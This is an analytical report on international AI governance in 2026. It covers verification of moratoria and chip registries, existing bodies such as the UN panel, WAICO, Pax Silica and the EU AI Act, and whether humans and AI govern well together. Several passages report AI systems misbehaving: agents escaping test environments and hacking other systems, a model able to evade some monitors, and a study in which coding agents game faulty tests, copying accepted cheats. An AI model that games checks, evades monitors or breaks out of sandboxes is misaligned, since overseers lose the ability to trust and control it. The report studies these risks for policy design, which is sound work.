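A moratorium needs the strongest verification because one hidden project could defeat its purpose if inspectors found it too late. The draft moratorium requires owners to register any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, but satellites can't reliably find even a cluster of 1,000. Inspectors would depend on chip records, staff and intelligence services to find smaller clusters.

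A joint project meant to have a monopoly has nearly the same problem, because a secret competitor would eliminate the lead that lets it slow down. Under MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ operations, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have been legal outside the project, so the limit would have to be much lower from the start.

An inspectorate like Belfield's also needs strong verification, but it could still work despite some failures. If its main job is to confirm that known companies test their largest models, a missed violation leaves one model untested, and the other inspections are still useful. If governments relied on it to prevent anyone from having a dangerous ability, its verification would need to be much closer in reliability to a moratorium's.

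Scientific panels and incident reporting need far less verification. A panel can use published research, voluntary tests and estimates like Epoch AI's, and one false statement from a company would seldom ruin an assessment. Governments would probably hide some incidents, but the incidents they did report could still warn others. Both can start before the hardware methods for verification are ready.

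Cheap AI most weakens the demanding designs, such as a moratorium or a monopoly. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in under two years, according to figures that Gomes cites. Inspectors who watch for large training runs would see little of how people use such models. Baker and colleagues think that verification probably cannot keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely. They see its role as monitoring the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before they spread. On that view, a moratorium or a monopoly delays the spread by a few years, and its value depends on how people use that time.

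A chip registry also becomes less useful the longer it is delayed, because inspectors would have to search for every chip sold before the registry started. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped AI chips with as much computing power as 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's total.

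## What existing AI institutions and agreements have done

As of December 2026, no international agreement in force limits how much AI a country may train or lets foreign inspectors count its chips. Governments and companies have set up about ten bodies and agreements on advanced AI, most of them since the summer of 2025. These are too new to provide much evidence of effectiveness, but they are better evidence of feasibility, because signing an agreement is a stronger sign of what a government will accept than answering a survey.

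### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It did so by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest thing so far to the "IPCC for AI" that researchers had proposed. Its 40 members come from every region and serve three-year terms, independent of any government, institution or company, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, gives as its central warning that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing abilities, and that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be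 too late to act.

The panel also found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. This is a problem for Trager and colleagues' proposal, in which an international organisation would certify national regulators, because few regulators could yet do the work. The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes a related finding that dozens of instruments for building ethics and human rights into AI are already in use but "rarely measure real-world effectiveness".

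The panel recommends no policies because its chairs thought that doing so would politicise the evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). But it plans a separate brief on how well governance instruments work, which could fill one of the largest gaps in the research.

The panel's first report came about 21 months after governments committed to the project in the Global Digital Compact, which is quick by UN standards. Annual reports may still be too slow. The panel estimates that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow between 2.7-fold and 5.7-fold in the ten months before the next report, due in May 2027.

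Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, along with more than 1,000 outside organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. They took on no duties. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which the chairs saw agreement emerging:

- AI could do a great deal for development if countries weigh its benefits against its risks.
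- Gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four points is a ban. Civil society groups had asked the chairs to include red lines, among them bans on lethal uses of AI and on AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

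One reason is that the participants want different things. Tanner and colleagues report that organisers received over 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group to put building capacity first, and most other groups put safety first. Countries without an AI industry have an obvious reason to want computers before rules on superintelligence. The American delegate spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty, while the European Union asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

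A smaller summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November had a similar balance. In their Call to Action, participants urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic amount of computing power. These pools resemble the shared computing centres that Yudkowsky suggested, but they would add chips where there are few and leave the largest clusters alone.

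At the summit, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, backed by "independent and credible oversight". The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. These are first steps toward an inspectorate, and no one at the UN had asked governments for this much at the Geneva meeting. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and member states had not yet chosen a successor who might press the idea. Even if governments met his deadline, the framework would be ready only four months before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

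### Rival clubs led by China and the United States

Unlike the UN, China has an AI treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua reported that by November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. None belongs to the G7 or the European Union.

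The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. Lianhe Zaobao's *上海原市长龚正等12名正部级官员履新职* reports that China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, and the Russian broadcaster Vesti reports that the Russian government accepted it on 18 November. The agreement may therefore need only one more country.

WAICO's members would coordinate their AI strategies and technical standards, develop open-source AI together, and run a platform that matches countries needing AI with countries that can supply it. The law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) notes that this applies only to civilian AI. Each member has one vote in the Council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two thirds of the members present and voting. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of those could pass a decision. Magliveras warns that if only three countries ratified, a single vote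 could be enough. This could happen with two members present, but only if one abstained.

WAICO will have no inspectors and no penalties for members that ignore its standards. Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS countries, says in the newspaper Kommersant that members would settle disputes by consultation, without binding arbitration. WAICO also lacks a permanent body of independent experts. Companies and individuals may donate if the Council approves, and the agreement sets no limit on one donor's share of the funding. A large donor, or China as the host, could gain extra influence even though members have equal votes.

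Tanner and colleagues report that some participants in a discussion at Brookings, an American think tank, called WAICO more an exercise in optics than a clear commitment. That seems a fair judgement of how much it will reduce risk. But WAICO went from proposal to signature in a year, half the time Intelsat's founders needed. Governments can evidently create an international AI organisation quickly when joining requires almost nothing of them.

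The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a partnership the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and others joined at its June 2026 summit, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Japan and South Korea had signed earlier, and Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Pax Silica therefore has some support from all five places that matter most for Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, but its declaration is not binding and does not make chip sales depend on inspections.

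One of its projects could still help with verification. The State Department is funding a platform that would record the origin of chips and minerals in transit, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. The platform is meant to speed up deliveries, but its records could later help fill a chip registry.

The two clubs may also make a worldwide agreement harder. Kazakhstan has joined both, and Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that it may exclude countries that also join the Chinese system. Many of Pax Silica's signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American models, because the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Allies in a US-led joint project would have the same worry and much more money at stake.

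### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

An agreement between the United States and China would matter most for a halt or any worldwide limit. So far the two governments have agreed to talk. After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Despite the name, the talks are not specifically about superintelligence in the usual sense, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

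The Chinese account of the meeting was vaguer, saying that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse, and that AI must stay under human control. The defence website War on the Rocks points out that the arrangement has no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either side's AI development. It regards the arrangement as a way to build confidence rather than as arms control, and compares it to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963.

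Neither the American nor the Chinese government has made clear what counts as an incident. In July, for example, OpenAI's tests of unreleased models led to a breach of the model-sharing company Hugging Face. American officials might see the breach as a domestic matter, though Chinese developers could face the same danger from their own agents.

A working channel could nonetheless prevent a disaster. According to War on the Rocks, a false AI-generated intelligence report nearly started a war between the two countries in the spring of 2026. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the players' response depended on whom they blamed for the attack, so one phone call could also have changed it.

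Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The American broadcaster VOA noted that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. It would also be very hard to verify, because an outside observer couldn't tell whether an officer had approved a strike after two seconds or not at all.

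Before that trip, Bessent also said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Such an exchange may prove more valuable than the military understanding, because inspectors cannot apply a common standard until both sides agree on how to test.

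The United States and China are still competing over AI while they hold talks. Two days before the leaders' summit began, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The American government is using chip controls to stay ahead and has not publicly offered China chips in return for restraint.

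### Voluntary promises and government testing

Companies have joined several agreements directly. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, and they promised outside testing "where appropriate". That phrase gives a company under pressure to release a model an easy excuse for skipping a test. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

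In September, American technology executives agreed at the White House to follow a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, according to The Express Tribune. An executive order that Trump signed in June also relies on voluntary cooperation. It lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release, and it expressly rules out compulsory licences. Tanner and colleagues observe that the order does not direct officials to use that access for testing.

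In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so most of the leading American developers have accepted government testing that no law requires. They might be less willing to accept it if a bad result could stop a profitable release.

CAISI belongs to an international network of AI safety institutes, which launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The institutes run joint tests and compare methods, but the network cannot make a company hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. China is not a member, and in July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology started its own initiative, inviting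 organisations worldwide to pool their tests and resources. If the two groups develop different tests, an international inspectorate will later have to reconcile them.

Voluntary measures can also lose political attention quickly. The G7 countries have a scheme under which AI developers report on how they manage risk. The G7 updated the scheme in May 2026, but its leaders did not mention it in the joint texts from their June meeting.

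### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has the only arrangement here with substantial penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The law applies in 27 countries and covers foreign companies that offer their models there, so American developers have to comply even though the US government never agreed to it.

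A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion, which is substantial but tiny compared with the cost of MacAskill's $1 trillion training run. Losing access to the EU market of about 450 million people would hurt the developer much more, but it would also cut European businesses off from a leading model, so the Commission may hesitate to exclude it.

The first important case may come soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. But some lawyers argue that the law exempts such research, as The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) explains.

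If those lawyers are right, the Commission could do little about a model that a company uses only to speed up its own research. In a fast takeoff, such a model would be one of the most dangerous in the world. Belfield and MacAskill would avoid this gap by regulating training runs as well as products.

Even a binding law can weaken under economic pressure. In 2026 the European Union postponed by 16 months the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The delay did not reduce the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models, but it suggests that governments may loosen AI rules before anyone knows whether they work.

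### Pressure from inside the industry

Some of the strongest demands for tougher rules come from the people building AI. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments could build such tools without first agreeing on when to use them, so this request is easier to accept than a halt.

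Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation for the leading developers:

- They would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their laboratories.
- The government could block a risky training run.
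- Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei opposes a general pause. The plan is closest to the national regulation at the base of Belfield's design, with a delay added for the risk that worries MacAskill most. If a company would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait each time would stretch the cycle to nine months, slowing progress by a third. Two such waits would also use up almost all of the six- to seven-month lead over Chinese developers that ChinaTalk estimated. The lead might shrink less than that, because Chinese developers would probably slow down too.

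David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is partly plausible, because Anthropic and OpenAI can afford evaluators and compliance staff more easily than a new competitor can, and they could shape the tests to suit their own models. But a company that only wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to let the government block its own training runs. The better response to capture is to have officials and independent researchers write the tests, but most governments lack the expertise to do this.

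Opposition to slowing down is strong in Washington. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. But he also said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Both statements could be true if he means rules that each country makes for itself, which would leave room for something like Amodei's law but not for an international agency. The industry is also divided, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants to continue at full speed. A few politicians want to go much further than Amodei, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who called in November for a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

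The Chinese government has not backed a slowdown either. In its latest five-year plan, it tells the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and its foreign ministry presents WAICO as a way to share AI's benefits. Chinese officials do pay attention to the dangers, since Chinese AI law already includes the categories of risk that international safety reports use. But participants in the Brookings discussion disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously before they saw evidence of AGI. Those policymakers would also have reason to distrust a slowdown proposed while American companies lead and the United States is tightening its chip controls. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to distrust the Baruch Plan.

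### Breadth against bindingness

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Main duty | Penalty | Closest proposed design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, reporting to all UN members | None for governments | None | Intergovernmental Panel on AI |
| UN Global Dialogue | 163 delegations in 2026 | None | None | A forum for building political consensus |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | Participants in one summit | None | None | Shared computing centres, but only to widen access |
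| WAICO | 38 founding members | Pay annual contributions | None for ignoring standards | The World Internet Conference's platform, but outside the UN |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | None that binds | Possible exclusion | Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement without inspections |
| US–China dialogue and channel | 2 countries | Talk and report incidents | None | The World Internet Conference's emergency procedures, without agreed responses |
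| Paris Call | 6 countries and 10 companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and incident alerts | None | The light checks that would come first in Belfield's inspectorate |
| White House code | American companies | Voluntary good conduct | None | Open global investment with light regulation |
| Network of safety institutes | 10 members | Compare and improve tests | None | The technical staff of an inspectorate |
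| EU AI Act | 27 countries, and companies that offer models there | Meet legal safety and transparency rules | Fines and loss of market access | Belfield's national regulation, enforced through trade |

The arrangements with the most members require almost nothing of them. The only one with real penalties is the European Union's, and its members already shared a parliament, a court and a market. None of the arrangements in the table resembles a moratorium or a joint project. The United States and China have each joined or founded several of them, but neither has accepted an outside check on its own developers.

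The lack of a binding AI treaty in 2026 is discouraging for the ambitious designs. It is strong evidence that governments will not have one working by 2028, but only weak evidence that they will never sign one. Weak agreements are quick to sign, so they always make up most of what exists in the first few years. The chemical weapons talks, for example, had produced no inspectors after two years.

Incident reporting has come further than any other measure. The Paris Call, the US–China channel and Guterres's proposals all include it, and the G7 discussed it in June. California law requires developers to report certain incidents, and the state has worked with New York on a common definition. Each scheme could still count different events, which would make their reports hard to compare. Governments would give up very little by agreeing on one definition. The US and China might also be able to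 cooperate on such a narrow, practical issue. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought the UN would achieve little of substance without cooperation between the two countries, and gave a joint response to incidents involving open-weight models as one example.

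## How well humans and AI govern together

Training enough experts to assess the most capable AI models would take most countries years. AI could do some of the assessment, and some governance models would make it a formal part of the governing body. Whether that improves decisions depends on what the AI is allowed to decide and on whether people can tell when it is wrong.

### Designs that give AI a part in governing

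In The Millennium Project's Delphi study, 51% of raters expected the multi-stakeholder body to be highly effective. This body would give each governance task to a separate narrow AI. For example, one program might check training data for bias, and another might compare a developer's electricity use with its declared training runs. Each would report continually to the body's human members and to national agencies.

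Officials could test such narrow AI programs one at a time and replace any that failed. But one panellist doubted that narrow AI could do more than calculate well-defined indicators, because checking an AGI's compliance can require judging whether it has violated an ethical principle. Today's general-purpose models can interpret vague rules, but they are much harder to check than a program with one narrow task. Another panellist proposed building millions of AGIs and letting them monitor one another.

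Justin Bullock's design gives AI a larger part. In *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he imagines a world with a single AGI, controlled mainly by a Global AGI Agency. *A Global AGI Agency* (Future of Life Institute, 2024), a summary of the original plan, describes a partnership between technology companies and a coalition led by the United States, the European Union and China. The United Nations and the IEEE, an engineers' association that sets technical standards, would house it jointly. Governments would subsidise projects and evaluate models, and the AI would serve public purposes as well as profit.

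The AGI itself would be an "open agency", an idea that Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, contrasts with a single agent that makes its own plans, possibly in secret, and carries them out. In an open agency, different AIs do different parts of the work:

1. People set a goal, a budget and a deadline.
2. Several AIs propose plans in a form that others can read.
3. Other AIs criticise the plans and help people choose one.
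4. A further set of AIs carries out the plan in small steps.
5. Independent monitors check the results, and people revise the plan.

People can overrule the system by rejecting every plan or by stopping it between steps. This protects them only if the AIs are independent of one another. A team of subagents that one model directs, like Fable 5.2's, is closer to a single agent than to an open agency.

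Readers of Drexler's essay objected that an open agency might be too slow to stop a hostile AGI. They also pointed out that an agency made of well-aligned parts can still be badly aligned, for instance if each part competes for a larger budget. A defender replied that AIs could do most of the checking, using perhaps 10 to 20 times as much compute as a single model. That would make the agency faster, but people would take little part in most of its decisions.

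Bullock lists ten challenges, most of which any joint project would face: international cooperation, centralised power, resistance from companies, weaker innovation and competition, fair representation, complex governance, and risks to security and information. The agency would also have to adapt as technology changed and would have limited democratic accountability. Because the world would have only one AGI, nobody outside the agency could use another to check its work.

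The remaining challenge, building an open agency at all, seems the most serious. If a single agent were cheaper or more capable, anyone outside the agreement would have a reason to build one. The agency would therefore need a monopoly as secure as the one MacAskill's project requires, and would have to include China from the start.

### One licence application, three ways

Suppose a company wants a licence for a new model and submits 20,000 pages of safety tests. AI could help with the review as a tool, an adviser or an administrator.

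| Role | What the AI does | Who decides | How people can overrule it | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Finds 200 pages on which a test is missing or a result looks odd | An official who reads those pages | By reading other pages and ignoring its flags | The real problem is on a page that the AI did not flag |
| Adviser | Recommends refusal and gives reasons | An official | By rejecting the recommendation | The official accepts whatever the AI recommends |
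| Administrator | Grants or refuses the licence, then monitors the model | The AI | Through appeals and spot checks | A bad decision takes effect before anyone notices |

These roles differ less in practice than on paper. A tool that selects the 1% of a file that an official reads has a good deal of influence over the decision. An adviser that officials never contradict is effectively an administrator, although an official still takes the blame for bad decisions.

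Spot checks can also miss most errors. If an AI administrator handles 200 applications a year and wrongly approves 2% of them, it makes four bad approvals. Officials who recheck a random tenth of its decisions would find one bad approval about every two and a half years, even if they caught every mistake in the files they read.

### Does adding a person improve the decision?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = +0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

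When people were better than the AI, the two working together outperformed either alone (+0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Teams also did worse on decisions than on creative tasks, which is discouraging for governance because it involves decisions such as whether to grant a licence.

In one of the experiments, when people looked for fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. When they classified pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI.

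A little algebra shows how hard it is to improve on a good AI. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. An official corrects a fraction *c* of its mistakes but also overturns a fraction *w* of its correct decisions. The official improves on the AI only if

*c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

If an AI is right 73% of the time, an official who reviews its decisions improves overall accuracy only if they are more than 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. The threshold rises to 19 times at 95% accuracy and 99 times at 99%. As the AI improves, a reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore start to do more harm than good.

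Average accuracy is the wrong target when licensing a dangerous technology, because approving an unsafe model can do far more harm than delaying a safe one. Suppose a licence requires approval from both an AI and an official, whose mistakes are independent. If the AI misses 5% of unsafe models and the official misses 40%, only 2% get past both. But if the AI wrongly refuses 5% of safe models and the official 20%, together they refuse 24%. If most applications are for safe models, adding the official therefore lowers average accuracy, but it also cuts the number of unsafe models approved by more than half.

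That protection disappears if the official simply follows the AI, because both then make the same mistakes. One remedy is for officials to record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

### Relying on AI too much or too little

People sometimes accept an AI's suggestion without looking further, and at other times ignore good advice because they distrust automation. Governments can also fail to use advice they accept. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field study of a tax department whose AI correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up. An AI inspectorate could have the same problem if its software found hidden chips and governments had not agreed on what to do next.

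The 2024 meta-analysis found no clear benefit from having the AI explain itself. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same 74 papers and offers a reason. Explanations were associated with better teamwork in studies where participants learned afterwards whether they had been right, and with worse teamwork in studies where they did not. The comparison is between different studies, so it does not prove that feedback caused the difference.

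If feedback does matter, AI licensing is a hard case. A tax inspector can visit an address and find an empty lot, but an official who refuses to license a model may never learn whether it would have done harm, and one who approves a deceptive model may learn too late. Regulators could create some feedback by adding test cases with known answers to the models officials review, such as models in which researchers have deliberately hidden a flaw.

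### Do results from older models still hold?

The 2024 analysis covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most of the AI in them could not write text or code. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
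| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 included AI alone |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern held despite a large change in technology, which is impressive because the two analyses share almost no studies. The small changes in effect size mean little because the margins of error overlap. In the update, teams did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. This result supports designs like Drexler's, although the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

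Particular results go out of date much faster. Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment with over 750 management consultants, who did more and better work with AI but did worse on tasks beyond its abilities. Some of those tasks are probably within its abilities now. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it must contain little about models released this autumn. As AI improves, there will be more tasks that AI alone does better than a person alone, and adding a person to such tasks has usually made the result worse.

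### AI as a mediator

Governing also involves getting people to agree, which an AI has done well in trials. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a mediator called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these rankings to run a simulated election and showed the group the winning statements. Members voted and wrote criticisms, and the system produced a revised statement in the same way.

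Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The preference was modest, at just over 56% according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The larger gain may be speed, because the AI took seconds and a person took minutes. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI at first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion, but gave minorities extra weight after reading the criticisms.

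According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the trials took place in April and May 2023 and used a version of Chinchilla, a language model that is now very old. Newer models should be at least as good at drafting. They may also be better at nudging a group towards a conclusion without anyone noticing, and the 2023 results can't rule that out.

A treaty negotiation would be a much harder test of the AI mediator, because governments hide how much they would concede, whereas the British participants had little to gain by misleading it. The system compares rankings, so a government could not gain by exaggerating how strongly it felt, but it could still misreport its ranking. Governments would also be unlikely to trust a mediator built by a company from a rival country, such as Google for China or Alibaba for the United States. The best early use is probably drafting compromise texts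 that every delegation is free to reject.

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that human attention still limits such systems, because participants have to read, write and return. It explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, which could include far more people. But the original participants moved closer together in their views by taking part, and AI representatives might reach a compromise that the people they represent have never considered.

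### When AIs supervise AIs

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives a reason for caution about having AIs check one another when people can't keep up. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish honestly. Cheating meant making the faulty test pass anyway.

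| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Some might have done so anyway, since in another experiment 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated once they learned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The figures in the table come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the jump to 94% is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

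Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent told the team that the test was faulty, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, and 82% did if the system already had. Cheating also carried over to new problems within the same conversation, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

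In a licensing agency, the closest equivalent of an accepted cheat is a wrongly approved licence. If the agency's AIs consult past decisions, they could learn from it that a missing safety test is acceptable. Vaid tested only programming tasks, mostly with one OpenAI model, and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so nobody knows how strong the effect would be in legal or technical reviews. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next.

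Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so an agency would do better to use models from several developers than to make Claude Opus 5.5 the supervisor. It should also start each case in a fresh session and confirm approvals with tests that the reviewing AIs have not seen. These precautions sacrifice some speed and experience, but they help keep the reviewers' mistakes independent.

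### What happens as AI outpaces its overseers

The same role for AI can strengthen one governance model and undermine another.

| Governance model | AI as a tool | AI as an adviser | AI as an administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate and licensing | Lets a small staff check many sites | Helps countries without experts, who may be unable to question it | Can repeat one bad approval many times |
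| Treaty that halts development | Searches for hidden chips | Helps interpret doubtful evidence | Could impose penalties for a false alarm |
| Joint project | Tests each new model | Members may vote on advice that none of them can check | Takes over power that the votes were meant to share |
| Open global investment | Helps regulators keep up with companies | Regulators may depend on the companies' own AI | Makes shareholders' votes and the government's veto less meaningful |
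| National project | Speeds up safety work | Gives leaders better information than their critics have | Replaces officials who might refuse an unlawful order |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Spots a rival's progress sooner | May make a mistaken warning more persuasive | Could attack before leaders have spoken |
| AGI that nobody owns | Helps defenders find weaknesses | Gives ordinary users expert advice | Leaves AIs to police one another, with nobody able to overrule them |

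Inspectorates gain the most from AI tools. Power monitors like Kimpson's might raise far more false alarms than human staff could look into, but software could filter out most of them and leave the strange ones to inspectors. But the best software may come from the companies under inspection, so an agency would need at least some models it had tested or trained itself.

A halt would give officials years to learn when to trust the most capable models, because those models would stop changing. In a fast takeoff, each model is obsolete before anyone has collected much feedback on its advice. Even under a halt, a violator with a secret, more advanced model might be able to deceive the older AI that inspectors use.

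Delegating to AI does the most damage to designs that spread power among many people. MacAskill's voting rules protect the allies only if their representatives understand what they are voting on. Bullock and colleagues fear that AGI could make a state strong enough to control its citizens, or leave it too weak to govern companies and groups that have AGI of their own. They recommend institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight, which will be hard to maintain when the AI is usually right and officials have many more files to read.

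How much humans should delegate to AI also depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, a supervising AI's mistakes will be unintentional, and better testing will find many of them. If it is hard, the supervisor may share the flaws of the model it examines or hide them, and a second AI from the same developer adds little protection. GPT-6.2 Astra can evade some monitors, which is a reason to plan for alignment being hard.

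A sensible compromise is to give AI more power to stop things than to start them. An AI administrator might be able to pause a training run for 48 hours, while only people could license a model, restart a run or lift a penalty. A mistaken pause would cost money, and an attacker might trigger one on purpose, but either is easier to repair than a mistaken approval. This rule doesn't work for deterrence, where stopping a rival means attacking it. People should make that decision even if they take longer. Trump and Xi agreed to roughly this for major military operations.
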